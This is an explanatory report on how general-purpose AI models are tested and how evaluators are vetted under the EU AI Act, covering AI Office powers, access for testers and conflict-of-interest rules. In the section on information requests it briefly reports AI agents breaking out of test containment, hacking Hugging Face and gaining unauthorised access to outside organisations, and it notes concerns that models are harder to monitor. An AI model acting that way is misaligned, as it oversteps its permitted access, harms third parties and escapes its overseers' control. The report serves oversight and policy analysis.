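# Third-party auditing of AI models and the accreditation of evaluators under the EU AI Act

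## Who tests AI models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of these rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which many of those products are built on. The few companies with the most capable models have the heaviest duties, including testing those models for large-scale dangers.

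Outsiders can also test the models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can test them itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. Developers can also bring in outside evaluators of their choice under a voluntary code of practice. No accreditation scheme for model evaluators is in force, so readers deciding how far to trust a test result need to know who chose the tester, who paid and who saw the findings.

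### General-purpose models and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can do many different jobs competently, and other companies can build it into many different products. That is close to the legal wording, which appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu's page for *Article 51*. The definition covers the large language models behind chatbots, but not models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

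The Act calls the developer the "provider". The term also covers a company that has someone else build the model and then markets it under its own name, and it includes companies based outside the EU.

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses computing power as a stand-in. According to the *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computing power needed to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large dataset. The threshold is a rule of thumb, so a model above it may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and one below it may be versatile enough to count.

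The threshold for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU, is a hundred times higher. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model crosses the threshold, or who learns that it will, must tell the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue at the same time that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

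The Commission can also classify a model below the computing-power threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that the Commission set up to advise the AI Office. Computing power is a useful trigger because a developer knows the figure before the model is finished. But it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, so someone still has to test the model.

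The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They have these duties even if they publish their models as open source.

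### What a model evaluation looks like

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do despite its safeguards. In July 2025 the AI Office joined a testing exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that evaluate AI. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests on AI agents, which are models that can act on a computer as well as answer questions. In a typical cybersecurity test, the tester gives the model a command line and a practice server with a security hole, tells it to retrieve a hidden file, and counts how often it succeeds over repeated attempts. Running such a test is easier than deciding what a success rate of, say, 40% on practice servers means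 for attacks on real ones.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) mentions evaluating models with question sets, standard benchmarks, adversarial testing (in which testers try to break the safeguards), and studies of whether people perform a task better with the model's help. Some evaluations are cheap and automatic, and a developer can run them at set points during training, while others need weeks of specialist work.

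A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. If the tester in the hacking example gives the model poor tools or too few attempts, the low score reflects the tester's effort more than the model's ability. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has published a few basic practices that members of the International Network have agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they build or run the test, and should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

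An audit is broader than a model evaluation. The auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, and may use model evaluations as part of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the audits it proposes for leading AI companies as rigorous third-party verification of safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. It argues for going beyond evaluations on the grounds that much of the risk lies outside the model. For example, a company may promise that thieves cannot copy its model, or that senior staff will halt a release if a test goes badly. Prompting the model would not show whether either promise holds. An auditor would have to inspect the security arrangements, read the records of past decisions and interview staff.

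The EU rules currently provide mostly for evaluation in this narrower sense. An outside body's test of a model does not show how the company behaves, though readers can easily assume it does.

Specialists in product safety also sort checks by who carries them out:

- In a first-party check, the maker examines its own product, as when a developer's staff test their own model.
- In a second-party check, a customer does it, for example a bank that tries out a model before building it into its customer service.
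- In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both the maker and the buyer.

The AI Office and the experts it brings in clearly fit the description of a third party. Evaluators hired by a developer are harder to classify. People usually call them third parties, and they are separate organisations with no interest in using the model, but the company whose model they test usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such financial ties and call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

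### Ways of vetting a tester

Someone should also check that testers are competent and independent. There are several ways to do this, and discussions of the AI Act often confuse them.

Accreditation is formal confirmation by an authoritative body that a testing organisation is competent and impartial for a stated task. The organisation keeps it from one client to the next, but the accrediting body can withdraw it.

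Public authorities in EU member states have long designated organisations, called notified bodies, to carry out the checks that the law requires for products. The AI Act also uses notified bodies. Its definitions, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), apply these checks, known as conformity assessments, to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers or police forces use in sensitive decisions, and not to general-purpose models.

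The Commission appoints an expert for a particular evaluation and checks that this person or organisation is suitable. The appointment covers only that evaluation and does not give the expert a general licence to test models for others.

A regulator can also grade evaluators against criteria and publish some of that information, but a published score does not authorise an evaluator, and those hiring can choose whether to consider it. The AI Office is working on a system of this kind for the evaluators that developers hire. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026 and released a report on the discussion on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the Office's aim as developing and communicating "(parts of)" a scoring system, and adds that the Office's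 views may change. It is therefore unclear whether the public would ever see a named evaluator's score.

As of December 2026, there is no accreditation scheme under the Act for people or organisations that evaluate general-purpose AI models, and the scoring system is only a proposal. On 27 November the AI Office was still asking experts about who could grade "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 suggests the AI Office itself as one possibility.

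Outside the Commission, Brundage and colleagues have urged the evaluation community to set up an accreditation programme with tiered certificates. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a similar case in the United States, arguing that safety claims still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they have picked.

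### The three routes

**The AI Office tests.** Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already gathered is not enough. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks. The AI Office chooses the model and the tests, the Commission bears the cost of its own staff's work, and the Commission receives the result. (In law the two are the same body: any reference in the Act to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission.)

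The same article allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do the testing on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission chooses the expert and receives the result. It presumably also pays, since it can hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement procedure, but the articles on experts contain no rule about fees. The developer can object that an expert fails the legal criteria but otherwise has no say in the choice.

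**Developers engage external evaluators to test their models.** The rule on this testing is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act, while others must show this another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on external evaluators and applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer chooses the evaluator, normally pays for the work, and receives the findings before passing them to the AI Office in the safety report it must submit before release.

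The AI Office distinguishes between the evaluators a developer engages and the experts the Commission appoints, although the same organisation could plausibly do both jobs. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited experts to the July workshop, states that the event would not cover the requirements for experts whom the Commission may appoint. A good score under the proposed system would therefore not qualify an evaluator to work for the Commission.

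### When the rules apply

Developers' duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. It promised to treat developers that had signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies.

Enforcement started on 2 August 2026. Since then, according to the European Commission's help pages for the Act, the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Office still says it tries dialogue first, but it has begun to use some of its formal powers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular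 meeting*, from late November, mentions requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models breached containment.

In July 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start date of the rules for many high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the package was still under negotiation. The chapter on those models still applies from August 2025, according to the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

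If a developer first made a model available in the EU before 2 August 2025, whether through an app, a download or a programming interface, the developer has until 2 August 2027 to make that model comply with the Act. For example, a company that released one model in June 2025 and another that September had to meet the Act's duties for the September model immediately, but has until August 2027 for the June model.

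## How the AI Office can test a model itself

A developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without the AI Office approving or testing it first, and there is no pass mark or certificate. The Office can test a model when it has a legal reason to look into that model or its developer. Most models will therefore probably reach the market without an official test, and a buyer can't conclude anything about a model's safety from the lack of one.

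Under Article 88 of the Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must give the work to the AI Office. National authorities that supervise other AI products can ask the Commission to step in. The Office can ask for information, test the model and require changes, roughly in that order.

### Asking for information

Article 91, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents that the Act requires the developer to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. For a model with systemic risk, these documents include the results of the developer's own evaluations. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information if at least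 a third of the panel's members agree, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about the duties that apply only to them.

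Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety advice. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen did not say at first which companies had received requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that in October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests.

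The word "simple" may matter. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine the company for ignoring it. EU competition law is similar in that a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer a formal decision.

Later questions concerned two incidents from the summer. During testing, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The scientific panel then helped write further questions. The European Commission says these covered every case in which a model had breached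 containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A developer's answers can describe its tests and safeguards, but the Office may still want to see for itself.

### When the Office may test a model

The two permitted purposes of an evaluation come with different conditions in the European Commission's text of Article 92.

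The AI Office can test any general-purpose model to check compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but sends only a summary of its tests. The Office could ask for the full records, and if those were also insufficient, it could test the model.

**To investigate systemic risks**, the Office can test only models with systemic risk, and it does not have to request documents first. The Act specifically mentions a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel as a trigger. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to include reasons and relevant facts. The Office can also start without an alert, for example after a developer reports a serious incident.

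These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Article 92 does not define "insufficient", so the Office makes that judgement, though a developer can challenge it in court. The Office can also investigate systemic risks without suspecting that the developer has broken the rules. In principle it could use this ground to test every new model from the leading companies, which would make the power more like routine inspection. But it would have to justify each request for access separately and have enough people to run the tests.

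Before any evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states and has no veto. The Office may hold another structured dialogue before it requests access, this time about the developer's internal testing and safeguards. That could help officials work out which version of the model to test and which tools they need. But it also gives the developer advance notice, which may be a reason to skip the dialogue.

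### What access the Office can demand

The Commission then issues a decision requesting access, which must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The deadline has no standard length. Until it passes, the developer can ask for more time, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 contains the practical rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 lists kinds of access the Commission may demand but doesn't explain what each is for, so the right-hand column below gives typical uses.

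| Access | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send the model thousands of prompts automatically and score the replies. The tester may see only what a customer would, after the developer's filters have blocked some answers. |
| Internal access | Use the model as the developer's staff do, perhaps without the filters, to learn what it can do when nothing holds it back. |
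| Source code | Read how the filters and other software around the model work, and look for ways past them. |
| Weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) | Retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards come off, or study its internal workings. This shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy. |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check that the model under test is the one customers use, and whether an agent could break out of its test environment. |
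| System state during an interaction | Pause an agent partway through a task, inspect or change what it has in memory, and see what it does next. |

The Commission may also demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This standard is useful because a company will struggle to argue that access is technically impossible when its own engineers use it every day.

The access must still suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the Office wants to know whether a chatbot gives ordinary users dangerous advice, it would struggle to justify demanding the weights. Developers guard these closely, since anyone who copies them has the model. But testers could have "access to model weights" without receiving a copy, by working with them on the developer's own computers.

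The Commission can set **minimum performance** requirements for latency, which is how quickly the model responds, and throughput, which is how much work it can handle at once. These can decide whether a test is possible. Suppose the Office has 200 hacking tasks and wants ten attempts at each, and each attempt takes an hour. That is 2,000 hours of work, which takes 83 days if the developer allows one attempt at a time and 20 hours if it allows 100 at once. Slow responses can also make a model run out of time on a task and look weaker than it is.

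More generally, the developer must make sure that technical or other constraints do not "materially impede" the evaluation. For example, an automatic system would probably suspend the account of a customer who tried hundreds of cyberattacks in an afternoon. The developer would have to make sure the Office's account wasn't suspended for doing the same.

**Switching off the logs.** Developers often keep records of what people ask their models. The Commission can require a developer to disable any logging that could track or record its access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that saw the test questions in its logs could train its model to do well on them without making it safer in general. It could also work out what the officials suspected. Some questions, such as those about biological weapons, may be too sensitive to leave on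 a company's servers.

This protection is limited because the developer already knows the purpose of the test, which the Commission has to give in its request. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the Office also has to trust that the logs are off unless it can inspect the infrastructure too. Turning off the logs also deprives the developer of a record it might want if it later disputes the result.

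The Office can then run the tests or have outside experts run them on the Commission's behalf. Neither Article 92 nor the Regulation prescribes particular tests, sets a deadline for finishing them, or requires the Commission to publish the results.

### What the Commission can do with the result

If a test raises concerns, the Commission can use *Article 93* of the AI Act to ask the developer to comply with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping documentation. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

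Only the request to reduce a risk depends on a test. The Commission can make this request only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, so documents alone are not enough, however alarming they are. The text sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, which is odd because these are harsher steps. The Commission would still have to show that restricting or withdrawing the model was "necessary and appropriate".

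The two sides may settle the matter through a structured dialogue. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies can promise to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law. The Commission can reopen a case if the developer breaks its commitments.

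Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The same maximum applies whether the developer breaks the rules on general-purpose models, fails to comply with a request for information, refuses access for a test or does not carry out a requested measure.

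Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but it appears to have confused this penalty with the one in Article 99 for misleading notified bodies or national authorities. If refusing a test carried a much smaller penalty than failing one, a developer that expected a bad result would have a good reason to refuse. Even with a single maximum, a rich company might prefer to pay the fine, and Article 92 gives officials no power to enter a data centre and take access themselves.

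Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can also see documents in the Commission's file under strict confidentiality terms, which gives them a chance to challenge how the Office ran its test. But they have no right to see the Commission's internal documents, and the Regulation does not make clear whether the raw record of a test would count as one.

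### Emergency orders

A full case could take months, so Article 5 of the Regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must find, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act.

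Interim measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission does not have to test the model first, and Article 5 does not limit how long an order can last. However, there must be an apparent breach, so a dangerous capability alone would not be enough. If a developer had assessed the danger properly and taken adequate precautions, the Commission would find it hard to justify an order.

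A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures. Articles 92 and 93 of the Act do not mention such measures, and the Commission created them in a regulation that is supposed to fill in the details of the Act. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability.

### Can the Office insist on a test before release?

Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not specify whether the model must already be on the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission "can evaluate models before release", but Article 92 contains no such statement.

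Other parts of the Act make compulsory testing before release hard to defend. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* includes a definition of a "provider" as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A company with an unreleased model could therefore argue that it is not yet that model's provider, even if it already sells others.

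On balance, the text gives the Office a clear power to test models that are already on the EU market, but only a doubtful one to demand access to a model that is still in development. Two arguments support the Commission having this earlier access. The duty to notify it about a model that will cross the systemic-risk threshold can apply before training ends, and the power to keep a model off the market would be of little use if the Commission could never act before release. But a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to hand over an unfinished model for testing, and an interim order requires an apparent breach. A developer can always agree to an earlier test.

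The Commission describes its enforcement of the Act more narrowly than some headlines do. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase" (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

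Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service. Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural, but the Commission has a practical point, since an exemption for laboratory work makes less sense once the work has damaged someone else's computers. No court has settled the question, and the Office could avoid it in many cases by waiting until release day to test the model.

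### Has the Office tested anyone yet?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Office had opened an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission's account of the scientific panel's meeting on 23 November describes requests for information and discussions about future work on evaluations, but no test of a particular model. Uuk's summary of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November does not mention a consultation about such a test either. The Office could still have started one privately, because the Act does not require it to announce a test.

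Some outside groups want the AI Office to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the EU currently relies on what developers say about themselves for the most demanding duties, and that it should be able to verify those claims.

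The Commission has at least mentioned its strongest powers in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

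## How the Commission selects outside experts

When the Commission wants independent experts to test a model on its behalf, it has to vet each candidate itself, because no accreditation scheme exists. The law gives the Commission a lot of discretion.

### What an expert must show

Article 92 of the Act borrows its conditions for these experts from Article 68, which sets up the scientific panel. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*, an expert must have:

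- particular expertise and competence in AI, including scientific or technical expertise
- independence from any developer of AI systems or general-purpose models
- the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

An expert must be independent of every company that markets an AI product, not only the one whose model is being tested. The Act also counts organisations that give their products away, so a strict reader might exclude a researcher whose university has released a free AI tool under its own name. The Commission doesn't seem to be that strict, since it reports that most members of the scientific panel, who must meet the same condition, work in academia.

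Articles 3 and 4 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out how to judge experts' independence and how to find suitable people, which the Act doesn't explain.

### Three ways to recruit

Under Article 4 of the European Commission's Regulation, the Commission normally selects experts through a call for expression of interest, which is a public invitation to apply. The call contains the selection criteria, so the Commission can wait until it writes the call to decide what kind of experience to ask for. It may put suitable applicants on a standing list and appoint experts from it without another selection procedure.

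This method is slow the first time and could be very quick afterwards. The Regulation sets no timetable, but the Commission's search for panel members took almost a year. It opened the call on 16 June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. A call for evaluators could move faster, since the Commission wouldn't have to fill 60 places or balance nationalities.

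As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a call for experts to join a standing list. The European Commission's call of 27 November invites evaluation specialists to a workshop and doesn't lead to an appointment. The delay was not long, since the Regulation had been in force for less than four months, but the Commission would have no list to choose from if a serious incident happened.

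The Commission could still appoint a member of the scientific panel directly. This is probably the fastest method, because the Commission has already vetted the members and knows how to contact them. Only members can be appointed this way, so applicants on the reserve list, who met the panel's criteria but didn't get a place, would have to join the panel first.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to direct appointments when the Commission consulted on a draft of the Regulation. It argued that the Act doesn't give the panel the job of testing models, and that appointing panel members raises doubts about impartiality. The legal argument is weak, since Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. The concern about impartiality is more serious, because a member who has warned the AI Office that a model is dangerous may find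 it hard to test that model with an open mind.

If testing a model could compromise a panel member's current work for the panel, the Commission must give that work to someone else. No rule requires it to choose a different tester if the panel work could compromise the test, although it could refuse to appoint the member as a tester for not being objective enough.

The Commission can also buy an evaluation through procurement under Article 167 of the EU's Financial Regulation. This route suits a testing company that can supply a whole team. A new competition would probably take months, so this route is a poor choice in an emergency unless a contract is already in place.

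### Can an organisation be an "expert"?

The Regulation does not directly state whether organisations can qualify as experts. Its wording suggests that they can, because the Commission has to check an expert's "ownership, governance, management", and a person has no owners. Procurement also makes most sense for organisations.

Other parts of the rules are clearly written for individuals. Each expert must declare any interests that could compromise their independence, including those of close family members. If the Commission hired a company, it would have to decide whether the company makes one declaration or everyone working on the test makes their own. Asking each person would be more sensible, since a company without conflicts can still employ someone who used to work for the developer.

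Panel members serve in a personal capacity and can't delegate their panel duties, so appointing one doesn't involve that person's employer.

### The scientific panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets two-year terms for the panel's members, which the Commission can renew. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These included model evaluation, but also developers' cybersecurity and methods for measuring training computation. Panel membership therefore doesn't show that someone can test a model well, and the Commission would still have to choose carefully among the 60 members.

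At least four-fifths of the members must also be citizens of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Based on the nationalities in the published list, 11 members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. They include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. When two candidates of different genders were equally qualified, the Commission preferred the one from the underrepresented gender.

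During their term, panel members can't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past ties are less of an obstacle. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to declare jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research support from the previous five years, as well as current investments and patents. Under the guidance, declaring an interest doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. The Commission can reject applicants with a conflict, or appoint them but exclude them from certain discussions and votes. It publishes the members' declarations.

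Panel members don't receive a salary, but the Commission pays them for leading or contributing to tasks the AI Office has requested, and it reimburses travel. Members can also start work on their own initiative, including on a warning about a dangerous model, but the rules provide no pay for that. This is an odd incentive, since the panel is most useful when it notices something the Office has missed.

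The panel can formally warn the AI Office by sending a qualified alert, which needs 31 votes from a full panel. Members can send one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. If it decides to act, three panel members advise it on what to do.

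The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, in Brussels and online, and members met in person for the first time. The European Commission reports that AI Office staff described their first enforcement actions in the morning, and that members spent the afternoon planning their initial work on evaluations and on most of the systemic risks the Commission lists. The report mentions no qualified alert. Nearly six months after their appointment, the members were still deciding what to do first, although they had already helped question OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped models.

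### How the Commission checks independence

Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755 lists what the Commission must take into account before it appoints anyone, including a panel member:

- **Shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources.** An evaluator would raise concerns if a developer owned part of it, had a seat on its board or lent it engineers. "Resources" could also cover free computing power, though the Regulation doesn't define the word.
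- **Earlier appointments by the Commission.** The Regulation doesn't explain whether these count for or against an expert. They could show that the expert is reliable. But an evaluator that gets most of its income from the Commission may be reluctant to contradict it.
- **Contracts with developers.** The Commission must look at contracts with any developer, not only the one under test, over at least the previous 12 months.

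None of these factors automatically disqualifies anyone.

In the March 2026 draft, the rule on contracts covered a period of 12 months, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final text says "at least" 12 months, which lets the Commission look further back if it has reason to.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, considered the draft too weak. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) pointed out that the draft focused on formal contracts and missed research funding, computing access and seats on advisory boards. The institute compared the draft with the rules of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European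 Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare a wide range of interests going back five years.

The final Regulation partly addresses this criticism. Experts must now declare any interest that might compromise their independence or reasonably appear to, which could easily include research funding. But the Regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish these declarations, so the public may never see those made by experts from outside the panel.

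Before appointing an expert, the Commission must separately assess whether they have suitable information security procedures or "access to" them. Experts could see a developer's source code or weights, so a careless one could do great damage. The words "access to" probably help academics, who could use someone else's secure facility. Experts must keep the procedures in place for the whole appointment and are bound by the EU's rules on professional secrecy.

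CCIA Europe wanted proof of good security to be a strict condition of appointment. The final text still only requires the Commission to assess security and take it into account, so in theory it could appoint an expert with weak security. That would be unwise, because a leak would give every developer a reason to resist later tests.

### How a developer can object

CCIA Europe also complained that the draft gave developers no formal way to object to an expert. It argued that a developer may know things the Commission doesn't, such as an expert's ties to a competitor or involvement in an old lawsuit. The final Regulation lets developers send "reasoned observations" if they think an expert doesn't meet the three conditions of Article 68.

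The developer's ability to submit observations about an expert is much weaker than a veto. The rule refers to experts the Commission has already appointed, so the developer may have no chance to comment beforehand. The Commission doesn't have to reply or pause the test in the meantime. It may, but doesn't have to, end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails a condition. A suspicion of bias wouldn't be enough.

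There is a good reason to make it hard to object to an expert. Almost every experienced evaluator has some past connection that a company could complain about, so a developer facing an unwelcome test could use an easy objection procedure to delay it for months. If the Commission later relied on the test to propose a fine, the developer could presumably raise the objection again in its written reply.

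The Commission can also end an appointment if the expert stops protecting confidential information, or if a material change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence. For example, the expert might sign a contract with the developer during the test.

The word "change" doesn't cover a conflict of interest that an expert hid from the start. Suppose Commission staff discover a month into the test that an expert hid a consulting job. The expert's circumstances haven't changed, and the developer hasn't sent any observations. The Future of Life Institute had proposed that hiding a serious conflict should end the appointment, but the Regulation doesn't list this as a ground. A well-drafted contract with the expert could fix the problem.

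(The Regulation also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. The ground based on developers' observations refers to paragraph 4 of Article 3, which is about data protection and security. It almost certainly means paragraph 5, which allows the observations.)

### An evaluator who recently worked for a rival

Suppose the Commission wants to test developer B's model, and the best candidate is a small testing company whose contract with developer A ended eight months ago.

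The company's old contract with A counts, even though A's model is not being tested, because it falls within the previous 12 months and the rule covers any developer. The Commission must therefore consider the contract, but can still appoint the company. A contract that brought in 5% of the company's income is less worrying than one that brought in 60%. The Commission would also want to know whether A still provides free computing power, whether anyone works for both companies, and whether A has hinted at more work.

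The company might be too hard on B because a bad result would please A, or too easy on B because it hopes B will become its next client. B might also worry that its secrets will reach A, and could send observations saying so. But a contract that ended eight months ago probably wouldn't "unequivocally prove" that the company lacks independence.

The Future of Life Institute proposed stricter rules, with a transitional period until 2 August 2028 during which past ties to developers wouldn't restrict appointments. The table compares the rules in force with those the institute proposed for after that date.

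| The company's contract | Rules in force | Future of Life Institute's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| With A, still running | Hard to reconcile with the duty to stay independent of all developers | Rules the company out |
| With A, ended 8 months ago | Commission must consider it, but can appoint | Rules the company out if it creates a conflict of interest |
| With A, ended 20 months ago | Commission may consider it | Doesn't count |
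| With B, ended 20 months ago | Commission may consider it | Commission must consider it, but can appoint |

The proposal would make decisions more predictable. It would sometimes be more lenient than the current rules, since a 20-month-old contract with A could never count against the company.

### Experience or independence

It is hard to become good at testing the most capable models without working with the companies that make them, because outsiders need a company's permission to study a model before its release, use internal documents, or test a version without safeguards. The evaluators with the most relevant experience therefore often have recent contracts with developers, which the Commission has to treat as a possible conflict of interest.

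A strict ban would leave the Commission choosing from a small group of experts, some of whom would be learning on the job. If one of them missed a dangerous ability, the developer could point to an official test that found nothing. But an expert who depends on developers for future work has a reason to go easy on them. The Future of Life Institute proposed the transitional period because it accepts that very few people are qualified. It also wants the Commission to pay for training and fund independent testing organisations, to make stricter rules realistic.

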